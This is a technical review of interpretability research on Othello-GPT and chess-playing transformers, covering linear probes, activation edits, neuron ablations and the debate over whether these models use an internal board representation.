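| Edit | Errors without the edit (null baseline) | Errors after the edit | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, linear | 2.723 | 0.10 | 96.3% |
| Flip a disc, nonlinear | 2.723 | 0.12 | 95.6% |
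| Erase a disc, linear | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99.3% |
| Erase a disc, nonlinear | 2.73 | 0.11 | 96.0% |
| Undo the latest flip of a disc, linear | 1.686 | 0.486 | 71.2% |

The two methods work about equally well for flips. They differ by 0.02 errors per case, or ten misplaced moves in a thousand cases, and the paper gives no margin of error. The linear edit is still better evidence, because gradient descent has much more freedom than a fixed vector to push the activations far from their normal range.

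The erasing result is the most accurate in the table, but it has little bearing on the choice between labelling squares by colour and by owner, which only the flips test. A square is empty or occupied under either set of labels, and a push towards "empty" means the same thing on both players' turns.

The last row is for a different variable, whether the latest move flipped a disc. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect this, and the probes were accurate by the middle layers. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just been flipped, which should make the network's predictions match a board where that disc had kept its old colour. This removed 71% of the errors. They take this as a sign that the network uses the record of flips to work out its next move.

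Another possible explanation is that the "flipped" direction contains part of the "yours" direction. In normal play the opponent made the latest move, so every disc it flipped now belongs to the opponent, and a probe for flipped discs can gain accuracy by using the "yours" direction too. Subtracting the probe's direction would then also push the disc from "yours" towards "mine", which is the ordinary flip edit at lower strength. Removing the "yours" component from the "flipped" direction and repeating the edit would separate the two explanations.

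### Replications in 2026

Two later papers repeated the additive edit at all eight layers. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) flipped or erased discs in 1,000 held-out positions and reported error counts near zero, even when they added the vectors for several squares together.

However, they searched for the best strength separately in each test case. They tried ten strengths from 0.25 to 2.5, and when flipping several squares they tried every combination of strengths, 100 for two squares and 1,000 for three. The results show that suitable strengths exist for almost every board, but not how well a single strength fixed in advance would work.

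Lee and colleagues also asked whether the directions for the 64 squares have anything in common. A linear probe learns a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state. Their alternative probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them by multiplication. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters, and edits based on it also left almost no errors. When they plotted the learned vectors for the three states, one axis separated empty from occupied squares, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. The network seems to represent ownership in much the same way across squares.

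Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained new networks on Othello and on variants with different rules. In one variant, DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. In every game, linear probes recovered whether each square was mine, yours or empty. In networks that had learned two games, editing the network's representation of the board in one game with probe directions from the other worked nearly as well as using that game's own directions.

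That transfer shows how much the two games share, but also how imprecise the test is. For Othello and DelFlank, the average cosine similarity between matching probe directions was about 0.67. If a researcher's direction has that similarity to the right one, a push of size α moves the right coordinate by 0.67α and puts 0.74α into directions at right angles to it. A strong enough edit can still move the right coordinate far enough to work, and the rest of the push may do no visible harm. A successful edit therefore supports the claim that the network uses something near the probe's direction, not that it uses exactly that direction. Chawla and colleagues also caution that editing all layers may "over-intervene" and that they did not fully tune the strength.

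### One vector, two colours

If the network stores ownership, adding the same vector should have opposite effects on a disc's colour depending on whose turn it is. Adding the "mine" vector for D4 sets m to +1. Since c = m × s, the disc should then become black when black is to move and white when white is to move. A vector for the colour black would make the disc black in both cases.

To test this, a researcher could add the same vector to positions with black to move and positions with white to move, and score the two groups separately. For comparison, the researcher could repeat the edit with the linear black/white probe's direction, which should fail in at least one group.

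None of the studies discussed here reports separate scores for board edits with black to move and with white to move, or tests the black/white direction alongside the mine/yours direction. These studies are Nanda's essay, the later paper by Nanda and colleagues, and the work of Hazineh and colleagues, Baldwin, Lee and colleagues, and Chawla and colleagues. The closest comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who found earlier that edits guided by linear black/white/empty probes left more errors than no edit. They made those edits by gradient descent instead of adding a fixed vector, so the comparison with the additive edit is only rough.

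The overall score still gives evidence about whether the "mine" and "yours" vectors work for both players. An average of 0.10 errors means 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If the vectors worked only when black was to move, then on white's turns they would push the disc towards the colour it already had, and each of those cases would still have about 2.7 errors. At that rate, 100 errors could come from at most about 37 such cases. White is to move in about half the positions of a typical game, so the same vectors must have worked for both players unless the benchmark contained almost no positions with white to move. A breakdown by side would confirm this directly.

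Baldwin also edited the other factor in the product, the side to move. A linear probe for the next player was more than 99% accurate, and its directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were nearly opposite. Adding one of them to the residual stream should make later layers compute as if the other player were about to move.

The expected effect of reversing s depends on how the network stores the board and when the reversal happens. The rules of Othello are the same for both colours, so swapping the colour of every disc along with the side to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. If the network stores ownership and has already worked out the whole board, reversing s alone represents this swap, and the predictions should stay the same. If s is reversed earlier, while the network is still working out who owns each disc, "mine" and "yours" should be reversed and the network should predict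 the other player's moves.

Baldwin's early edits had this second effect. In one example, an edit after layer 1 made the network predict the other player's legal moves, along with two illegal ones. The board probes showed no immediate change, but "mine" and "yours" mostly swapped over the following layers. The incomplete swap may explain the two illegal moves. An edit after layer 3 could still produce a fairly coherent reversed board.

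Later edits needed larger pushes to change the moves, as expected if the side to move matters mainly while the network is building the board. On that account, even a large push should have no effect once the board is finished, but Baldwin's results do not isolate that case. The edits also worked poorly in the first several moves of a game. Still, the reversal of the board would be hard to explain if the probes were reading absolute colour, because changing whose turn it is does not change the colour of any disc.

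### Strength and probability

Nanda described his edits as the weakest part of his investigation. He tried them on a few positions and had no benchmark. The first attempt worked with a strength of k = 1, but later ones were sensitive to k, and in one case he got a good result only after moving the edit from layer 4 to layer 3. When he flipped F5 and F6 together, which should have made G6 illegal, the effect was weaker and more fragile than with a single disc.

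Newly legal moves also tended to receive less probability than moves that had been legal all along. Nanda gives log probabilities of about −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones in the games he edited, and he regards a rise from −11 to −4 as a major effect. That rise takes a move's probability from about 0.002% to 1.8%, roughly a 1,100-fold increase, but an ordinary legal move has about 13.5%, more than seven times as much.

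The benchmark can miss this shortfall. It only ranks the moves, so a new move at 1.8% counts as fully correct if every illegal move has a lower probability. Lee and colleagues count any move above 1% as predicted, so the same move would pass their test too. An edit can therefore have a low error count even if the old board still has some influence. Detecting that influence would require comparing the probabilities themselves with the even spread that the network normally gives to legal moves.

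Nanda suggested several causes. He had trained the probe after layer 6 but used it at layer 4, and he had multiplied the existing coordinate instead of setting it. The network may also spread its computation over adjacent layers, so the old board may already have had some effect before the edit. Li and colleagues had also trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the activations and so encourages redundant copies of the same information.

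Some of the problems seem to have come from the probe and the tuning. Baldwin used probes for the right layer and added a vector of adjustable strength. In one example, a single edit at layer 4 flipped two discs at once. The moves that had become illegal lost essentially all their probability, and the newly legal moves received as much probability as the other legal moves. Baldwin also placed discs on squares where nobody had played. This worked nearly as well, although in a real game such squares are always empty, apart from the four in the centre.

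### Edits that reach other squares

Baldwin also shows an edit that went wrong. Changing the disc on A1 from white to black should not have altered the legal moves in that position, but the network gave a low probability to B4, which was legal. According to the probes, the edit had also turned the disc on B2 black, and the network's prediction matched that unintended board.

Pushing along one square's direction can also flip a neighbouring disc, because the directions for neighbouring squares are not perpendicular. Suppose, for illustration, that two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Pushing by −6 along one then moves the coordinate along the other by −1.8, so a neighbouring disc with a coordinate of 1.5 would end up at −0.3 and change owner. The overlap may exist in the network's own representation, or the probe may have introduced it. Neighbouring discs tend to have related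 states, so a probe trained only for accuracy can use the state of B2 to help predict A1.

The spillover shows that the edit was not selective, but it is also evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. The network's predictions matched the board that the probes read from the edited activations, not the one the researcher intended, and an error count would record this only as a failure.

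To avoid the problem, Baldwin tried replacing the whole board at once. This method uses a pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix to compute an activation vector that would produce the desired probe readings for all 64 squares. The new vector then overwrites the entire residual stream at the latest move. Because the calculation accounts for the overlaps between squares, changing A1 no longer has to change B2.

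Overwriting is a much harsher test than adding a vector, since it destroys everything at that position that the board probes don't specify. If the network needed much of that other information, its output should have become incoherent. Instead, overwriting in the middle layers produced moves that closely, though not perfectly, matched the inserted board. The inserted vector was not the only source of information, because later layers could still use the activations at earlier moves, which encoded the original game.

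Baldwin ran about 28,000 of these replacements and measured the probability the network gave to illegal moves. This probability was lowest for replacements at layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6. The original board mostly overrode replacements made too early. Replacements made too late lacked information the network needed to finish its predictions.

The same overlap can make an edit fail, as Baldwin found with a feature other than the board. In a new set of games, each game had a preferred corner, and the players chose the available move closest to it 80% of the time. A network trained on these games learned the bias, and probes identified the corner with up to 99% accuracy. But probes on a network trained without any such bias reached 93%, because the corner can be inferred from the positions of the discs. Adding the probe's direction for a different corner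 could change the move the network rated most likely, but Baldwin never managed to reverse the preference fully, and adding more of the direction made all the moves about equally likely. The edit immediately disturbed the board representation, which later layers restored. The result can't show whether the network stores the preferred corner separately, because the probe's direction was too closely tied to the discs.

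### Which layers to edit

The additive edits of Nanda and colleagues changed the predictions reliably only when they covered enough layers, whereas Baldwin's examples needed just one layer. Edit strength may explain part of the difference, since one large push at layer 4 can equal several small ones. But Baldwin tuned the strength on individual examples and gives no error rate for the single-layer flips to compare with the 0.10.

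Hazineh and colleagues instead trained a linear map that reverses the probe, turning a board into an activation vector, and inserted that vector at a single layer. These edits worked in the middle of the network but not in its last two layers. As well as comparing whole sets of move scores, they flipped each disc in turn and recorded how the score of one chosen move changed. In an example at layer 6, flips that would make an illegal move legal raised its score, and flips that would make a legal move illegal lowered it.

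Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. But editing the board in the one-layer networks did not change their predictions to match, and Hazineh and colleagues conclude that such networks do not use the board causally. A network with four layers and one head behaved like the eight-layer network.

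The conclusion about the one-layer networks is slightly too strong. If the edit changes the single layer's output, only the final matrix comes after it, and that matrix can't work out a new set of legal moves from a changed board. The edit would then fail even if the MLP inside the layer had already used the board.

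## Othello-GPT: which parts of the network read the board

When a researcher flips a disc along the "mine" and "yours" directions, Othello-GPT's predictions change to match the new board. This doesn't show whether its predictions depend on those directions in unedited games. One way to test that is to look for neurons that take the board as input, switch them off during unedited games, and see which predictions get worse.

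Each of the network's eight MLPs contains 2,048 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a function called GELU, which turns negative sums into values near zero and leaves large positive sums almost unchanged. It then adds a fixed vector v to the stream, scaled by the result:

a = GELU(w·x + b)

x′ = x + a v

The input weights w form a vector in the same 512-dimensional space as the probe directions, so a researcher can compare the two directly.

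### Neuron 1393

Suppose the residual stream is x = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + …, with one term for each square. Then w·x = m₁(w·d₁) + m₂(w·d₂) + …, and w·d₁ is how strongly the first square affects the neuron. Dividing w·d₁ by the lengths of w and d₁ gives their cosine similarity. For scale, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035.

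Neuron 1393 in layer 5 (the sixth layer, counting from zero) led Nanda to relabel the discs. Its input weights mostly match the probe directions for C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine. In Nanda's notation the letters are rows and the columns start at 0, so these squares are neighbours on a diagonal. C0 is a legal move in this pattern because a disc placed there would trap the opponent's disc on D1 against the player's own disc on E2.

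A simplified version of the neuron shows how a weighted sum can detect the pattern. Let e be 1 if C0 is empty and 0 otherwise, and let m(s) be +1 if square s is "mine", −1 if it is "theirs" and 0 if it is empty. The sum e − m(D1) + m(E2) − 2 equals 1 when the whole pattern is present and is zero or negative otherwise.

A weighted sum of absolute colours could not detect this pattern. The neuron would have to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 when black is to move, and to the reverse when white is to move. Because these cases are opposites, any weights that raise the sum for one lower it for the other. A constant large enough to activate the neuron in both cases would also activate it on boards without the pattern. The neuron is therefore evidence in itself for the new labels, since a single neuron can use ownership directly but not colour.

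Nanda reports that the probe directions account for 64% of the neuron's input weights. If this is a share of squared length, the figure for a random vector would be about 24%, because the board takes up roughly 124 of the 512 dimensions. The 64% may be somewhat too high, since the probe directions overlap and Nanda didn't correct for double counting.

Nanda also compared the neuron's activations on boards with and without the pattern. Nearly all the high activations came from boards with the pattern, but many of those boards produced negative activations. The pattern seems to be necessary for the neuron to fire but not sufficient. The output vector v raised the score for C0 strongly, as expected, but it also raised the score for D1 a little, which is puzzling because D1 is occupied whenever the pattern is present. Nanda suggested testing his reading by replacing the neuron's activation with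 its average, but he didn't run that test.

Weight comparisons can also mislead. The output vectors of several layer 4 neurons matched the probe's "empty" directions, but they matched the directions the final matrix uses to score a move on each square even better, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Nanda at first thought these neurons computed whether a square was empty. He then realized that this would be strange so late in the network, since a square is empty unless somebody has played there, and one attention layer can compute that. The probe's "empty" directions probably overlapped with the scoring directions because a move with a high score almost always goes to an empty square.

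### Rules for whole layers

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this kind of reading to whole layers. For each neuron, it fits a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs flipped by that move. Each path through the tree consists of up to four yes-or-no questions, such as "Is D1 theirs?", and ends in a predicted activation. The paths with high activations together form a readable rule, which lists combinations of squares, any one of which makes the neuron fire.

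The trees were trained on 6,000 games. In layer 5, they explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The remaining neurons may still read the board, because four questions are too few to cover the five squares involved in a line with three trapped discs.

A good fit is only a correlation, so the study also replaced neurons while the network ran. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the tree's output replaced each well-fitted neuron, but accuracy fell sharply when the same neurons were removed or fixed at their average activation, most of all in layers 5 and 6. Later layers therefore depend on these neurons, mostly for information that can be computed from a few facts about the board.

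### Switching off the neurons for one pattern

Flipping a square gives evidence that setting the board changes the predicted moves, but the effect may travel through a dormant pathway that carries no information in ordinary play. Switching off neurons in an unedited game (ablation) removes part of the ordinary computation without giving such a pathway anything new to respond to, so a prediction gets worse only if it depended on the removed part. The ablation is therefore evidence that the network uses the neurons that respond to the board in ordinary runs.

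The ablation experiment uses two patterns of three squares for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Either pattern makes a move on the square legal. The study picks one of the two at random and sets the activations of the neurons whose rules match it to zero. It does this in positions from 500 games where only the chosen pattern is present and, as a control, in positions where only the other one is. Zero is close to a neuron's normal output when its pattern is absent, so the ablation should not push the network far from its usual range.

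| Effect on the legal move | All 60 squares, chosen pattern | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, chosen pattern | 48 outer squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Average fall in score before softmax | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
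| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

By every measure, the effect is larger on moves that need the pattern. It is a little under twice as large for the average probability, and ten times as large for the strictest threshold on the 48 outer squares. The paper's summary gives a range of 5 to 10 times, which fits only the stricter thresholds on those squares. The analysis left out the other 12 squares, next to the centre, after they had given weaker results.

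Even on the outer squares, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. It remained more probable than the illegal moves in nearly every case, so counting wrong moves would have missed most of the effect. The study concludes that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

The trees identify neurons from the true board, so the ablation alone doesn't show that the neurons read the pattern from the probe directions. Trees fitted to the probe readings worked about as well, but this adds little evidence, because the readings match the true board over 99% of the time. The weights provide better evidence, because the squares that mattered in a neuron's tree tended to be those whose probe directions matched its input weights. A direct test would flip D1 along its probe direction and record whether neuron 1393 switches off.

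Another direct test would be to remove the board directions from the network's activations during ordinary games and check whether the predicted moves get worse. An appendix to the same study removes the directions that separate a square's three states after layer 5 and trains a new probe on what is left, but it gives no results for the moves. Probe accuracy falls from 99.4% to 33%, the level of guessing, and the study concludes that the network has no second copy of the board. (Always giving a square's most common state would usually beat 33%, so the figure presumably weights the three states equally.) The new probe was linear and read the same layer, so it could have missed a nonlinear trace or information at the positions of earlier moves.

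### The "bag of heuristics" argument

The rule-based study grew out of a forum report by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They think the network adds up many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, and argue that it probably has no single compact algorithm for Othello. However, they say they can't exclude a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

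Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. They then looked for neurons that were active whenever one of a group of patterns for the same move was present, and almost never otherwise. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, and a looser criterion raised this to 90.6%. Because one neuron often covers several patterns for the same square, switching it off should also affect some moves that rely on a different pattern. This may partly explain the sizeable control effects in the later study.

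Lin and colleagues also switched off individual pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average. In layer 7, the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 points, so those neurons normally lower it. They suggest that these neurons even out the probabilities, since the network trained on games in which all legal moves were equally likely. The last layer may therefore mask some of the effect of earlier ablations. Nanda saw signs of this when he altered earlier activations and the final MLP lowered a move's score less than it had before.

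The network also seems to build its board from rough rules. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study behind the report, describes one rule that pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule makes mistakes when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct them.

Some readers of the report doubted that a collection of local rules was an alternative to an algorithm. One pointed out that a program with nested loops would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a machine ran all the checks in parallel. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the rules. Another reader noted that a transformer can't compute the current board from the finished board of the previous move, because by the time a layer can look back at that board, the current one is finished too.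 The network has to work from partial results, so rules that are usually right and need later correction may be close to the best it can do.

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar proposed that the MLPs detect flips with rules of a fixed form, in which a certain number of "mine" discs lie in one direction before a "yours" disc. His tests disproved this, which he regards as mild evidence against the report's description of individual neurons.

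This disagreement is mainly about how the network computes the board and how short a description of that process could be. Even Lin and colleagues' pattern neurons respond to ownership and promote the matching moves. But their results suggest that the network reads the board as separate lines, which is all the rules of Othello require.

### Tracing the board without editing it

Switching off parts of a network can make other parts compensate, as the last layer seems to show. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to avoid this by tracing contributions through ordinary runs. They trained a smaller Othello network with six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, then used sparse autoencoders to break down the output of each attention layer and MLP into features.

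Once the attention weights are fixed, attention outputs are weighted sums, so they are easy to divide among earlier features. MLP outputs are harder to divide because each neuron applies a nonlinear function. For functions of the form z × σ(z), such as GELU, He and colleagues hold σ(z) at its actual value and divide z among the features that contributed to it. A feature that works by keeping a neuron switched off may then get no credit, since σ(z) is close to zero.

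In one game, they traced how the network computed that the eighth move, played by white, had flipped a black disc. Three features from the first attention layer represented the white, black and white moves on the line. An MLP feature in the next layer combined them and marked the middle disc as "mine". Across the network, features representing the board appeared mainly in the middle layers, while features for legal moves appeared in the last MLP and directly raised those moves' scores.

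We would expect this order if the moves come from the board. But He and colleagues studied individual inputs and did not claim that the same circuits operate throughout the game. As a check, they removed features one at a time and measured the effect on a single MLP. For 180 features, the two methods' lists of the five main contributors had an average overlap of 0.68, which is about the overlap when four of the five agree. They did not remove a circuit and test whether the predicted moves changed.

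Cao and colleagues changed the network's input instead. In 1,000 positions, they compared a move that flipped exactly one disc with another legal move that did not flip it. The probe's score for "mine" relative to "theirs" on that disc differed by about 14 between the two moves, a very large gap. The board representation therefore follows the flipping rule. But changing the move also changes much else in the network, so the comparison can't isolate what later layers read from the board representation.

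They also replaced single moves with illegal ones and trained linear probes to detect the change. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, which fell to 78% when they also had to identify the broken rule: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, or making a move only the other player could make. A method without labels, which measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next, did better than chance but much worse than the probes.

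Othello-GPT trained only on legal games, so every move in its training data was legal. A direction that separates legal from illegal moves can't have carried that information in those games, however accurately a probe reads it. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims and the next experiment, pushing activations towards an illegal move, to future work.

### Legal moves before the board

If the network always computed the board first and then used it to compute the moves, the correct board should appear in the same layer as the correct moves or an earlier one. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly and the first layer at which the top-ranked moves matched the legal ones. They obtained the move rankings by applying the network's final matrix to the output of each layer.

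From around move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Probe accuracy also fell in late positions. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network had stopped computing the full board because it no longer needed to, or had found another method because the board had become too difficult.

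The comparison is stricter for the board than for the moves. If a probe were 99% accurate on each square and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 right only about half the time. The moves become easier to get right by chance as the board fills up. With six empty squares and five legal moves, a network that represented only which squares were empty would find the correct set by chance one time in six, and it would always be right if all six were legal. The probe identified empty squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention layer, so this information is available almost immediately.

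Nanda and colleagues therefore tried looser criteria for the board, such as requiring only 90% of squares to be correct, or only the discs that make each legal move possible. The legal moves still came before the board in some endgame positions, so a strict criterion can't be the whole explanation. The network may have a shortcut that combines empty squares with simple facts about their surroundings.

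But the board still affected the predictions late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edit in 1,000 positions after move 30, it left an average of 0.112 errors, against a null baseline of 1.988. This is a 94% reduction, nearly as large as in the main benchmark.

They offer two explanations. The network may contain several circuits, including a shortcut for endgames that doesn't rely on its representation of the board. Or it may start with a rough guess from simple features and gradually correct it in later layers as its representation of the board becomes clearer.

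A fully separate shortcut that determined the moves would be hard to reconcile with the edit's result, because many of the old moves should then have survived. Gradual refinement explains the result more easily, and it fits the finding that both the board readings and the predicted moves generally improve from layer to layer. Lin and colleagues also saw legal moves rise gradually. Illegal squares next to a disc scored higher than other illegal squares, as if the network were using adjacency as a first approximation. A shortcut could supply that approximation, so the two explanations may partly describe the same process.

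The endgame edit is weaker evidence against a shortcut than its low error count suggests. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, so they may also have changed the information that an early shortcut uses, or overridden the shortcut with a larger change than occurs in normal play. They also sampled from all positions after move 30, including many where the board may have appeared in an earlier layer than the moves. A better test would use only positions where the moves appear first, and edit the board only in the layers after the moves appear. If the predictions still changed to match the new board, later layers must be able to use the board to revise the early prediction.

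## A chess model: removing pieces and changing the estimated skill of the players

Researchers had successfully edited versions of Othello-GPT trained on random legal moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, points out that the same methods had given poor results on a network trained on human games. He suspected that the network had seen too few games, only about 133,000, though it may also be that a network forms a usable representation of the board only when its training data cover the rules evenly. He turned to chess, for which he could download 16 million human games from Lichess.

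He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". These records usually give the piece and the square it moves to, but not where it came from, so the network has to keep track of the pieces. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, which is rated about 1300. Memorisation can't explain this, because none of 100 sampled games still matched a training game by the tenth turn.

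### Labelling the pieces

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square into one of 13 states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. He trained one set of probes on positions with white to move and another on positions with black to move. Within each set, labelling pieces by colour is therefore equivalent to labelling them as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model, compared with about 75% in untrained networks.

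Separate probes for each side would succeed whether the network stored colour or ownership. The evidence for ownership comes from Karvonen's earlier essay, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024). There, a single linear probe for white and black pieces, trained on both players' turns, reached only 86% accuracy. That is not much better than chance on colour, since on a board with 24 pieces, a probe that identified every kind of piece and every empty square but assigned colours at random would get about 52 of 64 squares right, or 81%. Karvonen concluded that the network represents pieces as "mine" and "theirs", and guessed that it uses one procedure to choose moves for both players. He does not report a single ownership probe for both players' turns, the test Nanda and colleagues ran on Othello-GPT.

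Other chess models seem to encode colour linearly. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained a 12-layer network on games from the same Lichess collection, written in a notation that gives the starting square of every move. A linear probe with fixed white and black labels classified 97.0% of squares correctly from the last layer. Empty squares inflate that figure, but accuracy was 91.8% on squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one. The difference from Othello may arise because a chess piece never changes colour, so a network can record its colour once.

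### Removing the piece that was about to move

Karvonen's board edit has three steps.

1. Find the move that the model rates most likely, and note the piece and its square, such as a white pawn on c2.
2. Subtract the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream, x′ = x − αp, at several layers. The game record stays the same.
3. Sample five moves from the edited model and check whether they are legal on the board without that piece.

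Removing the piece the model was about to move makes the test harder, because the model's preferred move becomes illegal. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's second essay on the model, explains that removing a random piece would leave most moves legal, and that the model might never have moved that piece anyway. The table gives the percentage of sampled moves that were legal, over 5,000 positions.

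| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | Piece removed | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | Piece removed | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The null baseline is about 41%, so the edit eliminated 87% of the illegal moves in the larger model and 84% in the smaller one.

The subtraction made the larger model less likely to move the pawn on c2, and it also made the pawn's square available to other pieces. The first effect alone could explain much of the improvement, because the model would choose another piece, and most of those moves are legal with or without the pawn. But 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal on the new board and only 85.4% on the original one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the new board. Karvonen's example is a queen moving from d3 to c2, which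 is impossible while the pawn is there. The unedited model made illegal moves only 0.1% of the time, so the first effect alone doesn't explain these moves.

This measure is less complete than the one for Othello, which also counted legal moves missing from the predictions. A model trained on human games gives bad legal moves little probability, so a missing move is not necessarily an error. The chess edit also doesn't test whether the network labels pieces by colour or by owner, because the removed piece always belongs to the player to move and its square becomes empty under either labelling. Testing this would require turning one of the player's own pieces into an opponent's piece of the same kind, on both white's and black's turns.

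### Strength and layers

Karvonen tried different edit strengths and sets of layers and reports the best result for each model, though he did not search exhaustively. With the probe directions scaled to length one, the best strength was 1.5 for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger one. When the strength was too low, the model made the same illegal moves as before, and when it was too high, the model produced random characters.

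He also searched for the best strength separately in each position, which raised the rate of legal moves to about 98%. Because he chose the strength by checking whether the moves were legal, he treats this result as an upper bound. In another version, he adjusted the strength so that the probe's score for the removed piece was always −10. This resembles Nanda's suggestion of setting the coordinate to a constant, but it did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than subtracting a fixed multiple. Adding the direction for an empty square also lowered the success rate.

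Editing a single layer of the smaller model could work almost as well as editing several.

| Edited layer | Legal moves on the new board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Editing the middle layers worked best, as in Othello-GPT. Editing the first two layers did worse than no edit, and editing the last layer had almost no effect.

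Even the best edits were not very selective. After Karvonen removed the pawn on c2, the probe readings for the other pawns also became less distinct. Some of the remaining 8% of illegal moves may come from this damage and others from errors in the network's own representation of the board, but the legal-move rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### A replication with a random control

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the removal in a different 12-layer chess model, trained on 94 million Lichess games. They added up the probability the model gave to legal next tokens instead of sampling moves. A token is usually the starting square or the destination of a move. Over nearly 500,000 edits, tokens that were legal on the board without the piece received 88.8% of the probability on average,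 compared with 41.0% without an edit. Both figures are close to Karvonen's.

They also added a control that Karvonen does not report. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, whereas the probe's direction left it unchanged in 0.05%. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size. Directions derived from sparse autoencoders left the legal share at about 41%, practically the same as with no edit.

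Davis and colleagues used fixed white and black labels, and their test positions included both players' turns. Their success doesn't establish that the network stores colour, because the same edit could work in a network that stores whether a piece belongs to the player to move. In that network, a probe for "white pawn on e4" would have to fit "my pawn" on white's turns and "your pawn" on black's turns. The probe's direction could capture what the two have in common, a pawn on e4, and subtracting it would still empty the square.

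In one example, Davis and colleagues moved pieces instead of removing them. After the moves e2e4 and d7d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to moving white's pawn on e4, which could capture the black pawn on d5. They then edited two black pawns at once, moving one from d5 back to d7 and the other from e7 to e5. This left the pawn on e4 with no legal move, since it had nothing to capture and the square ahead was occupied. The model's probability of moving it fell to almost nothing, and the probability of moving the pawn on d2 became 76%. This is a more demanding test than removing one piece, but they show it for only one position.

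### Evidence against use of the board

Balogh and Jelasity reach the opposite conclusion. They trained 24 chess models and report that in most of them, the board read by a probe has no causal role in predicting the next token. They tested this by having a program play legal moves chosen to make a model reply with an illegal one, rather than by editing the activations. In one version, the program chose moves that maximised the board probe's error. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have been especially likely to cause illegal replies. Against the standard model trained on 10 million random games, they caused one in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random legal moves and 97% for moves chosen directly to make an illegal reply likely.

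Even when the attack on the probe succeeded, errors in the board that the probe read usually didn't explain the model's illegal moves. In models trained on the larger datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal replies would have been legal on that board. The model usually made an illegal move even though a correct enough board was available in its activations. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the change in activations that would improve the probe's answer with the change that would improve the next-token prediction, and found that the two directions were almost perpendicular.

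But all of these probes read the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board, as in Othello-GPT. Karvonen's edit of the last layer raised the legal rate by only 1.5 percentage points in a network where an edit at layer 5 more than doubled it. Balogh and Jelasity's results are therefore compatible with the models using the board in their middle layers. The illegal replies do show that these models don't always apply the rules correctly to the board, but not whether they use the board at all.

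### Changing the players' skill

A network that predicts moves in human games should benefit from estimating the players' skill, since a strong player and a beginner often make different moves in the same position. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one.

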